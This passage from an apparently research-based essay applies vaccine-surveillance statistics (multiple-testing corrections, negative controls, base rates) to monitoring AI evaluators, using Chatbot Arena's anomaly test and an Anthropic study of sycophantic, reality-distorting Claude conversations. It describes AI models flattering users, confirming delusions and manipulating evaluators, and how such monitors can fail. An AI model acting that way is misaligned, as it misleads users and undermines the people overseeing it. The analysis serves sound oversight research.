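Without a correction, the company would declare all six results significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.005. Only law and medicine meet this threshold. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, to 5%.

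Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict procedure in 1995. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of k × 0.05 / 10. The company finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then flags that subject and every subject with a smaller p-value. History, ranked fifth, is the last to pass, so the company flags five subjects, including finance, which misses its own threshold.

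This procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false (counted as zero when there are no findings). The 5% limit applies to the average over many uses, so more than 5% of these five findings could be false.

Both corrections lose power, but under Benjamini–Hochberg the loss depends on how many signals are real. In the example with 100 signals, the power to detect each real one falls from 80% to about 25% under Bonferroni and about 33% under Benjamini–Hochberg. If 50 of the 100 were real, Bonferroni's power would still be about 25%, but Benjamini–Hochberg's would rise to about 66%, because its thresholds loosen as small p-values accumulate. Restoring 80% power under Bonferroni would take about 2.4 times as much data. To detect a rise from 41% to 46%, each group would need about 3,700 judgments instead of 1,540.

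Bonferroni makes sense when a finding would lead directly to drastic action, such as withdrawing a model. If a finding only starts an investigation, some false findings are tolerable, and a company able to do the extra work might accept a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%.

### Correlated signals and signals that keep arriving

A monitor's signals are rarely independent. If the same raters judge law, medicine and finance, a tighter deadline could raise all three rates at once. If 20 tests at the 5% level always agree, the chance of at least one false finding is 5%, compared with 64% if the tests were independent. The average number of false findings is still one, because all 20 tests give a false finding together 5% of the time. Several simultaneous alarms may therefore have one ordinary cause and should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

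Bonferroni's guarantee holds for any correlation between the tests, though the correction is stricter than necessary when tests tend to agree. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A version that holds for any correlation divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. In the example above, only law would remain significant under this version, compared with two findings under Bonferroni.

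The company could also use betting tests. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas showed that a similar ranking of the gamblers' wealth controls the false discovery rate, however the bets are correlated. With ten bets that each started at $1, the company could declare one finding if one bet had reached $200, or two findings if two bets had each reached $100. The guarantee applies directly if the company compares the bets at a time it fixed in advance.

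These procedures also need the complete list of results, but a live monitor may add new signals every month. A simple online method divides the 5% into ever smaller parts, for example by giving the j-th test a threshold of 0.05 / (j(j + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The thresholds never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, so this method limits the family-wise error rate.

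Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari proposed a method that multiplies each of these thresholds by one plus the number of earlier findings. After four findings, the tenth test would have a threshold of 0.23% instead of 0.045%. This method controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent. But if a monitor has found nothing before its hundredth test, the threshold for that test would be about 5 in a million, and it would miss almost any real shift. The company could restart the procedure each year, but the guarantee would then cover only one year at a time.

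### Negative controls and empirical calibration

None of these corrections would have prevented the misleading seizure result, because they all assume that the p-values are accurate when nothing has changed. Bias breaks that assumption. Negative controls, which are comparisons where no effect is expected, can show how often this happens.

In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccine. They chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe and hepatitis C, and tested them monthly for nine months. One design compared outcome rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year. The other compared each person's outcomes in the weeks after vaccination with the rest of their record, excluding the month before vaccination.

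For each harmless outcome, the researchers calculated the apparent effect of the vaccine. If the only error were chance, these effects would scatter around zero by about as much as their standard errors predict. Any further scatter, or a shift of the whole group away from zero, indicates bias. The researchers summarized the bias as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Empirical calibration then tests a new result, b, with standard error s, by calculating

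z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

The table shows the percentage of the 93 harmless outcomes that the tests wrongly flagged. The target was 5%.

| Correction | Comparison with the previous year | Comparison within each person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated looks only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Repeated looks and bias | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the previous year as the comparison, the maximized test still flagged 17 of the 93 negative controls, which are outcomes the vaccines are not believed to cause. The test corrected for repeated looks, as designed, but not for bias in the comparison. Comparing people with themselves avoided most of that bias, though the researchers could not have known this without the negative controls.

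In Schuemie and colleagues' simulations, calibration often made the tests miss more real effects when bias was present. They also concede that it is a leap of faith to assume that the harm under study has the same kind of bias as bruised toes.

### Negative controls for evaluators

A company can compare a model with itself by sending answers from one unchanged model to its evaluators under two version names, then running the full monitoring procedure on the results. Any difference the monitor reports is a false alarm.

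A negative control has to reproduce the conditions of the real comparison. If the company normally compares judgments from before and after an update, its negative controls should compare judgments from different months in which the model stayed the same. Two samples from the same week would not include the effects of new deadlines or new raters.

Suppose the false-approval rate rises by 5 points after an update, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Without calibration, z is 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.003. Suppose also that past comparisons of unchanged models had an average difference of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 2 points beyond what sampling error explains. The calibrated z is (5 − 0.5) / √(2² + 1.8²), or about 1.7, and the p-value rises to about 0.05. Even unlimited judgments would lower the p-value only to about 0.01, because they would eliminate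 the sampling error but not the 2-point standard deviation.

Schuemie and colleagues say that calibration typically uses 50 to 100 negative controls. A company with a year of stable history has only 11 pairs of neighboring months. It can get more comparisons by splitting each pair by subject, but many of the same disturbances would affect them.

Comparing a model with itself also can't reproduce the bias that arises when a more accurate model's remaining errors are harder to spot. To check for this bias, evaluators could judge the new model's answers with the explanations removed. If they still approve more of its wrong answers, persuasive arguments are not the whole cause. This control works best for short answers, such as a number or a diagnosis, which contain little persuasion.

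### Following a signal through investigation

The one Datalink signal that changed policy concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (varicella). Klein, Fireman and colleagues (2010) report in *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* that, after about 43,000 doses, the weekly test found more seizures than past rates predicted.

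The researchers first searched every period of 1 to 21 days after vaccination for clusters of seizures. After correcting for the hundreds of periods they had tried, they found a cluster on days 8 to 10. Visits for fever peaked at about the same time. Neither seizures nor fever visits clustered after the chickenpox vaccine alone, so the pattern fitted a reaction to the measles component.

Reviewers who did not know which vaccine a child had received then checked the data by reading 451 medical charts. They confirmed that 94% of the recorded events were acute seizures and 87% were fever-related. The proportion of fever-related seizures was similar for the combined and separate vaccines, so miscoding could not explain the difference between them.

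The full study compared 83,107 children who received the combined vaccine with 376,354 who received separate injections on the same day. The combined vaccine roughly doubled the risk of a seizure on days 7 to 10 (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Many children in the comparison group had been vaccinated years earlier, so changes in how seizures were coded could have biased this result. The researchers therefore also used a self-controlled analysis, which tested whether seizures were more concentrated on days 7 to 10, relative to later months, after the combined vaccine than after the separate ones. A coding change would affect both periods alike. This analysis gave a similar estimate of 1.92.

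About half of the combined doses in the full study were the same ones that had raised the signal, so the study was not an independent replication. The data from that first half may also have overstated the risk. But Klein and colleagues cite a separate study that also found more fever-related seizures on days 5 to 12.

In February 2008, the CDC's advisory committee heard the preliminary evidence and dropped its stated preference for the combined vaccine without waiting for the larger study. After that study, the CDC recommended separate injections for a first dose at that age unless the family preferred the combination. The extra risk was about one seizure per 2,300 doses.

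Investigators should plan how they will investigate a signal before they see one, because otherwise they can keep trying analyses until one gives the answer they want. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes a framework from Mini-Sentinel, a US drug safety program, in which investigators start with such a plan, then check the data and the program code before turning to other study designs.

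For evaluators, the plan could start with checks of the rating software, the trusted labels and the list of active raters, since faults there are common and quick to find. New readers could then recheck a sample of the approved wrong answers, as the chart reviewers did. The company could also have the same raters judge old and new answers together, to see whether the rise is greatest where the model argues at length. If the signal remains, a randomized study with new questions and new raters would avoid reusing the judgments that produced the signal. Meanwhile, the company could delay the model's wider release, just as the committee acted on preliminary evidence.

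### Exposure that nobody records

The Datalink records who received which vaccine and on what day. A company can record which model wrote an answer and who judged it, but not whether the answer manipulated that person. Most of a new model's answers may be harmless, and including them dilutes the measured effect of any manipulative ones.

Suppose one wrong answer in ten contains a misleading argument that raises its chance of approval from 41% to 71%. The overall false-approval rate rises by 3 points, and detecting that increase takes about 4,250 judgments per group. If the company could identify the misleading answers, it would need about 40 judgments of them and 40 of comparable answers without the argument.

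The missing record also rules out the analyses that made the seizure finding convincing. Klein and colleagues could look for a cluster of seizures on particular days after vaccination because they knew when each child was vaccinated. Manipulation might work within one answer or build up over months, so nobody knows which periods to compare. A company can randomly assign raters to models, but this measures the average effect of all of a model's answers, even if only a few of them mislead anyone.

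Vaccine surveillance also has more independent outcome data, because a doctor who diagnoses a seizure has not usually been affected by the child's vaccine. In AI evaluation, the person who supplies the data is the one whose judgment the model may have distorted, so the monitor depends on trusted labels from people the model has not influenced.

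## Flagging unusual voters on Chatbot Arena: what an alarm means when the target is rare

A company that cannot record which answers manipulated someone could instead look for evaluators who judge oddly. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies before seeing the models' names, has tried this with its voters. The site ranks the models by these votes. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 and describes a test for anomalous users.

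The test was meant to find careless or meaningless voting, such as votes from someone who typed "hi" 100 times, not manipulation by an AI. But Chiang and colleagues tried it on users they had checked by hand and published the errors, so we can calculate how often an alarm would be right if the target were rare.

### A p-value for every vote

The test compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. A vote scores 0 if the user prefers the model that comes first in the site's list and 1 if the user prefers the other. The p-value of a new vote is

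p = (1 + number of earlier votes that score at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose that 799 of 999 earlier voters preferred model A, which comes first in the list, and the other 200 preferred model B. A new vote for B has a p-value of 201/1,000, or 0.201. A new vote for A has a p-value of 1, because it scores 0 and every earlier vote scored at least 0.

Fisher's method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in the 1920s, combines a user's p-values into one score. After j votes, the score is

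−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pⱼ)

Small p-values make the score large. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score follows a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom and averages 2j. The test checks the score at five random points between the user's first and hundredth votes, so that users cannot plan around the checks. A Bonferroni correction limits the false-alarm probability of each check to α/5.

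Fisher's method wastes evidence when votes can take only two values. In the example, each vote for B adds 3.2 to the score, and with α = 0.1 the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. A user who chose B all ten times would score only 32.1 and would not be flagged, though an ordinary voter would do this about once in ten million times. Counting votes for B, with the same false-alarm limit, would flag any user who chose B in at least six of the ten votes.

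The formula also ignores unpopular votes for the first model in the list, since their p-value is always 1. A two-sided test would count them.

### A trial on 50 users

Chiang and colleagues picked out 25 anomalous users whose questions were highly repetitive or meaningless. They compared this group with 25 randomly chosen users who had cast at least 50 votes and whose questions looked normal. The table gives the results from *Chatbot Arena* for two settings of α. Sensitivity is the share of anomalous users that the test flagged, and specificity is the share of normal users that it did not flag.

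| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users flagged | 13 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Normal users flagged | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Sensitivity | 52% | 84% |
| Specificity | 96% | 68% |

Chiang and colleagues describe the test as reaching "90% true positive and 60-70% true negative rate". The 90% appears to be the share of flags that were correct at α = 0.1 (13 of 14, or 93%), and it matches neither sensitivity. Similarly, 24 of the 36 unflagged users were normal (67%). Both shares depend on the mix of users, and half of the users in this trial were anomalous by design.

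The eight normal users flagged at α = 0.3 are hard to explain, because Fisher's method is so conservative with two-valued votes that the published formula should almost never flag someone who votes like the crowd. Either the software differed from the formula or normal users differ from the crowd more than the test assumes. The second explanation is plausible because the test doesn't account for what the user asked. In a small comparison scored by an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 on 97% of prompts about programming games but only 53% of prompts about movie recommendations. Someone who asked only about movies would often vote for the model that most voters reject.

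The trial also provides little information about typical users, who had cast fewer than three votes each on average. The anomalous users were blatant enough for a person to pick them out. Those the test missed did not always behave abnormally, so the test would probably miss more than half of a group that behaved more subtly.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose 1% of users are anomalous and the test has the sensitivity and specificity measured at α = 0.1. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 52 of the 100 anomalous ones and 396 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 52 of the 448 flagged users, or about 12%, would be anomalous.

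Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate b:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all users who are anomalous and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged for any reason. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

| Base rate | Flags that are right, α = 0.1 | Flags that are right, α = 0.3 |
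|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | 93% | 72% |
| 10% | 59% | 23% |
| 1% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

These values are very uncertain because the specificity estimate is based on just one false alarm in 25. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm probability runs from about 0.1% to 20%, so at a base rate of 1%, the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 84% down to 3%. The uncertainty in the sensitivity matters much less. Its interval runs from 31% to 72%, which would move the 12% only to between 7% and 15%.

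Anyone using such a test on a rare target should therefore spend most of the validation effort on normal users, who are also easier to find. For half of the flags to be right at a 1% base rate and 52% sensitivity, the false-alarm probability must be at most about 0.5%. To be 95% confident of that, a company would have to test about 570 normal users without a false alarm.

### The strength of an alarm

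Bayes' rule is simpler with odds. The odds that a user is anomalous after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an alarm is for an anomalous user than for a normal one:

odds after = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

At α = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 0.52 / 0.04, or 13. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so an alarm raises the odds to 13 to 99, which is again a probability of about 12%. For an alarm to be right half the time at this base rate, it must be 99 times as likely for an anomalous user as for a normal one. Even if the test caught every anomalous user, with the same 4% false-alarm probability, the ratio would be 25 and only 20% of alarms would be right.

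A second alarm from the same test would add less evidence than an independent one, because a normal user with unusual interests is likely to trigger the same test again. If the two alarms were independent, the ratio would be 13 × 13 = 169, and 63% of users flagged twice would be anomalous.

The same rule applies to an alarm about a whole workforce. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has a likelihood ratio of 16. If one model update in 100 made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers, about 14% of alarms would be right. For half of them to be right at the same power, the company would have to lower the false-alarm probability to about 0.8%. Detecting a rise from 41% to 46% in the rate of approving wrong answers would then take about 2,400 judgments per group instead of 1,540.

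Collecting the extra judgments is practical, but it would not prevent alarms caused by new deadlines or harder questions, which may be more common than manipulation.

### When to act on an alarm

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let P be the probability that the alarm is true. Acting on a false alarm has a cost, C_false, and failing to act on a true one has a cost, C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − P) × C_false, and the expected cost of not acting is P × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

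P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The table applies this rule to three responses, with invented costs in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of not responding if it is true | Act if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get second ratings of the same items | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Exclude the rater | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Halt a release | 900 | 300 | 75% |

An alarm with a 12% chance of being true would justify second ratings but not exclusion. Halting a release usually requires stronger evidence because a needless delay is expensive, but the threshold depends on the ratio of that cost to the cost of releasing a manipulative model. If releasing a manipulative model would cost 9,000 units instead of 300, the threshold would fall to 9%, and the same alarm would justify a halt.

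A response that takes little effort can also provide the evidence for a more drastic one, as in the staged investigation of a vaccine signal. Suppose a reviewer reads each flagged user's questions and votes, and finds fault with 90% of anomalous users and 5% of normal ones. This check has a likelihood ratio of 18. If its errors are unrelated to the test's, finding fault raises the probability that the user is anomalous from 12% to 70%, enough to exclude the user. Finding nothing wrong lowers it to 1.4%, close to what it was before the user was flagged. At five minutes per user, checking all 448 flagged users would take about 37 hours.

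The test's sensitivity should also depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Among the same 10,000 users, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 would catch 32 more anomalous users but flag 2,772 more normal ones. That is about 87 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 87 times as much harm as a false alarm. It might be worthwhile if flagged users only face a five-minute check, but almost certainly not if they are excluded.

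### SciArena's use of the test

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later platform that has adopted the test. Researchers use the site to compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. Its first votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Anyone can now vote, but the ranking counts only votes from users who pass the anomaly test and agree to the site's terms.

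The trial on Chatbot Arena does not show how well the test would work on a site for researchers. Such a site probably attracts fewer people who type nonsense, and a lower base rate would make a larger share of the flags false. A false flag may also do more harm there. Two experts who judged the same answers agreed 82% of the time on average, so sincere specialists often differ, and excluding one who disagrees with the others could remove the only voter who knows a subject well. Sending flagged votes to another specialist would be safer, though specialists' time is scarce.

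Excluding unusual users also does not remove ordinary mistakes. Three of SciArena's researchers reviewed a sample of votes from the public and judged 12 of 133 (9%) to be wrong. If those mistakes are spread evenly across sincere users, nobody's voting record will stand out. Rating individual items a second time can still find such errors.

### E-values for voters and for rankings

A user's p-values are not fully independent. Chiang and colleagues thought that e-values, the measure of evidence used in betting tests, could solve this problem and make their method more rigorous, but the versions they tried had low power.

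One likely reason is that votes carry little information about who is careless. Suppose a user votes at random on pairs where 80% of people prefer the same model. A well-tuned bet with a 10% false-alarm limit would detect this after about 12 votes on average. If 60% prefer the same model, it would take more than 110 votes. If opinion is evenly divided, no test of the votes alone can distinguish a random voter from anyone else. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows closely matched pairs more often because they are the hardest to rank, which makes the ranking more efficient but also makes careless voters harder to detect.

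Anytime-valid methods have done better on the rankings themselves, which people consult repeatedly as results arrive. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times. Ordinary methods with a 5% error limit made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, while their betting method did so in 1.6%. At a single planned check halfway through, the betting method matched or beat the strongest ordinary method on five of six real benchmarks, but ordinary methods certify more differences when the planned check is early.

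Khosravi and Huo's method requires every model to answer the same questions, so it does not cover votes like Chatbot Arena's. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) gives another method for fixed sets of questions, which limits the chance of making any false claim about a pair of models. For votes that compare two models, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate bet on each claim that one model beats another. With 20 models there are 380 such claims, and Khosravi and Huo note that the method divides the error limit equally among them. For a 5% limit, a bet that starts with $1 must therefore reach $7,600 instead of $20, which takes about three times as many votes.

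This is acceptable for a ranking because each model on Chatbot Arena had about 8,000 votes on average. But these methods show only which model voters prefer, so, like an A/B test of approval, they don't detect manipulation.

### When most voters are persuaded

The anomaly test has a more serious problem with manipulation, because it treats the majority as normal. Suppose model A persuades 80% of voters to prefer its wrong answers to model B's right ones. With the earlier counts, choosing A adds nothing to a persuaded voter's score, while a careful voter who checks the facts and chooses B adds about 3.2 to theirs each time. After 20 such votes, the careful voter's score is 64.2, above the threshold of 60.4 at α = 0.1. If the site then excluded flagged users, it would remove the people who had resisted the manipulation, and model A's lead would grow.

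Voters on Chatbot Arena miss some errors that careful readers find. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check answers with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The agreement is good for a public website, but the gap means that a voter can be in the minority because they were more careful.

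A monitor for manipulation should therefore compare evaluators with trusted labels rather than with one another. Comparing evaluators with one another is still useful for finding random clicking or a misunderstood instruction, because these problems affect a few people while most judge normally.

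## 1.5 million Claude conversations: measuring rare harms and their trend

When a target is rare, false flags can outnumber true ones, as they might among Chatbot Arena's voters. They also make the target look more common than it is, which distorts estimates of how often an AI misleads people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

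The study measured possible harm to users, not manipulation of appointed evaluators. In many of the worrying conversations, users asked Claude for validation or instructions and accepted what it gave them. But users are also evaluators when they rate a conversation, and a user whom Claude has misled may give that conversation a high rating.

### How the study classified conversations

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. A larger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one's potential to distort the user's actions, value judgments or beliefs about reality as none, mild, moderate or severe.

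For beliefs about reality, a mild rating meant Claude had flattered the user or let minor errors pass. A moderate rating meant it had supported questionable beliefs, for example by agreeing that a neighbor was probably spying through the user's television. A severe rating meant it had confirmed delusions or made up information. In one example from the instructions, a user wants to invest their life savings, and an AI tells them that predicting Bitcoin from the phases of the moon could be a real advantage.

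The AI judge also checked conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion for signs that it had happened. For example, a user might say Claude had opened their eyes and then end a relationship, or might regret sending a message Claude had written. The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
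| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

Signs of actual distortion can be more common than severe potential for distortion because they also appear in conversations with moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual distortion are likely a lower bound, since many people who act on bad advice never return to tell Claude.

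### Sampling error and classification error

The 0.076% rate represents about 1,140 conversations. Its standard error is √(0.00076 × 0.99924 / 1,499,397), or about 0.002 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.072% to 0.080% if the conversations are independent. If each affected user had contributed four of the severe conversations, the interval would still be narrow, at 0.067% to 0.085%.

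The interval accounts for sampling error but not for classification errors. If the procedure wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those errors alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, or about 750 of the 1,140 flags. Sampling more conversations would not help, because the false flags would increase in proportion.

An error rate of 1 in 2,000 across all 1.5 million conversations corresponds to a higher rate for the larger model, which rated only the 110,233 that passed the screening. It could produce 750 false flags by wrongly rating about 1 in 150 of those as severe.

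Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such mistakes in 1978. The observed rate combines true and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity were 80% and specificity 99.95% (1 false flag per 2,000 conversations without severe potential), the true rate would be 0.00026 / 0.7995, or about 0.033%. The table shows other possibilities consistent with an observed rate of 0.076%.

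| False flags among non-severe conversations | Share of flags that are false | True rate if sensitivity is 80% | True rate if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.095% | 0.152% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 0.083% | 0.132% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 66% | 0.033% | 0.052% |

The true rate could therefore be half or twice the published rate, a much wider range than the confidence interval. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. In this table, the figure ranges from 33,000 to 152,000.

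### What the validation supports

The researchers checked the AI judge against one person's ratings of 50 English-language conversations. Each conversation received seven ratings, three for harm and four for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. The AI judge matched the person exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%.

These figures cannot be put into the correction formula, because they pool seven different scales and because the researchers deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure a very low false-flag rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 non-severe conversations with no false flags.

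Agreement within one level is also a weak test of the severe rate, because a moderate rating and a severe rating count as agreement. About 6,100 conversations in the main sample were rated moderate for reality distortion. If 5% of those should have been rated severe, the severe rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, or about a quarter.

Sharma and colleagues had even fewer examples for checking the classifiers of actual distortion. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have flagged many more conversations. Their argument limits how high the false-positive rate could be, but it doesn't show that most of the flags are right. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 2,100 could produce the 0.048% rate without detecting any true cases.

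The screening stage is better documented. On 5,000 user-rated conversations, it removed 11.7% of those in which the full classifiers found moderate or severe potential. If it removed the same share of severe cases in the main sample, correcting for this would raise the severe rate from 0.076% to 0.086%.

Reading flagged conversations would be a more efficient check. If reviewers confirmed 140 of 200 randomly chosen severe flags, the confirmed rate would be 70% of 0.076%, or 0.053%, with a confidence interval from about 0.048% to 0.058%. This estimate would exclude false flags but would still omit missed cases. Reviewers could look for those among conversations rated moderate, where they are probably most common.

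Privacy makes this difficult, because no person read the conversations in the main sample. Reviewers could instead check conversations that users rated, since rating a conversation shares its text with Anthropic. However, the share of correct flags might differ in rated conversations, because it depends on how common the harm is.

Sensitivity may also vary by topic. The software engineer who writes as Aphyr doubts that reality distortion is rare in software work. Aphyr describes a document in which Claude wrongly claimed that a program avoided a startup delay, and people who repeat such claims sincerely. This is one engineer's experience, but the study's definition excludes incorrect code and wrong calculations, and its screening removes purely technical work. The low rate for software therefore doesn't show that programmers seldom believe false things Claude tells them. Software made up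 about 40% of conversations, so if the study missed severe potential in 1 in 1,000 of those, counting them would raise the overall rate by 0.04 percentage points.

### How much data a trend requires

The sample-size formula for comparing two groups of judgments also applies to rare harms. The table shows how many conversations are needed in each period to detect a change from a baseline rate of 0.076% for severe cases, with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

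| Rise in the severe rate | New rate | Conversations per period |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.152% | 31,000 |
| By half | 0.114% | 103,000 |
| By a fifth | 0.091% | 567,000 |
| By a tenth | 0.084% | 2.2 million |

These numbers are large because severe cases are rare. A sample of 31,000 conversations would contain, on average, about 24 severe cases before the rate doubled and 47 afterwards. Even the full study was too small to reliably detect a 10% rise from one such week to another. If severe manipulation of evaluators were equally rare, a company that collected 10,000 judgments a month would need data from about three months before a doubling and three months after to detect it.

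False flags make a trend harder to detect, even if their rate stays constant. If false flags account for 0.05 percentage points of the observed 0.076% and the true rate doubles from 0.026% to 0.052%, the observed rate rises by about a third, to 0.102%. Detecting that change takes about 206,000 conversations per period, compared with 31,000 for a doubling with no false flags.

A company needs less data if it concentrates on topics where harm is more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Detecting a rise of a tenth, to 8.8%, would take about 19,000 such conversations per period. But the company would have to assume that moderate cases are a useful guide to severe ones.

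### The rise in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in conversations that users had rated. They classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 in each full month. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. The share with signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1% by August, then partly declined.

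The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If 2% of conversations were flagged in one month, a sample of 43,000 per month would be large enough to reliably detect an increase of about 0.3 percentage points. It is much harder to tell whether Claude's behavior had changed. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it developed gradually over several months. Anthropic also says that sycophantic behavior has declined across generations of its models.

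Sharma and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. Better models may also have given users fewer technical failures to complain about, leaving harmful conversations as a larger share of those rated.

Fewer complaints about technical failures could make harm appear to rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 30 are harmful and 300 are complaints about technical failures. If the complaints later fall to 100 and nothing else changes, 30 of 800 rated conversations are harmful, and the rate rises from 3% to 3.75%.

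The ratings allow a rough check on this explanation. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of all ratings in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the only change had been fewer complaints about harmless conversations, the harmful share would have increased by about 11%. That could explain a small rise but not a doubling, unless the kinds of conversations that users rated positively also changed.

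Public complaints cannot settle the question either. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) collected users' reports that ChatGPT had reinforced false beliefs, and used word lists to count common themes in posts and comments. It calls the counts "estimated instances rather than true prevalence". Such counts also miss conversations that nobody complained about.

*Who's in Charge?* later appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the measurement. Comparing results between companies would still need care, because another chatbot may attract different users.

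### How a changing mix imitates a trend

The overall rate can also rise because what people discuss has changed. In the following invented example, conversations are either personal or technical, and harm is much more common in the personal ones.

| | First year | Second year, only the mix changes | Second year, personal conversations also get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that are personal | 10% | 20% | 20% |
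| Harm rate in personal conversations | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Harm rate in technical conversations | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall harm rate | 1.25% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Harm rate with the first year's mix | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.45% |

In the middle column, the overall rate rises by 60% although neither kind of conversation has become more harmful. Calculating a separate rate for each group, called stratification, reveals this. To get a single figure, the analyst multiplies each group's new rate by its share in the first year and adds the results. In the last column, the higher rate of harm in personal conversations accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1.15-point rise at the first year's mix.

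In the ratings data, the six topics with the highest rates of potential harm became more common, and potential harm also became more common within those topics. A change in topics therefore cannot explain the whole rise in potential harm.

Stratification adjusts only for the groups the analyst defines. Conversations about relationships might shift from choosing gifts to coping with abuse without a change in topic label. Stratifying by user vulnerability could help, but if a more flattering model encouraged people to reveal their problems, the adjustment could hide some of the model's effect. Fewer technical complaints could also raise the harm rate within every topic.

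An A/B test would give a better comparison if the company classified the conversations in both groups. The company should sample from all conversations, because the new model may also change which ones users rate.

### Users' ratings of flagged conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated conversations. The share was higher when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. It was also higher when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, possibly because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which is unsurprising because those signs often include regret.

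Approval was therefore a misleading signal, as it was with the GPT-4o update. The monthly thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while potential harm also became more common. Users rated whole conversations, so these trends don't show that they liked the harmful parts, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less flattering reply.

When the conversations took place may also explain part of the difference. Users approved more conversations of every kind from May 2025 onward, so if two thirds of the flagged conversations came from that period, this alone would raise their average approval by about one point. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, but comparing conversations within each month would also be useful.

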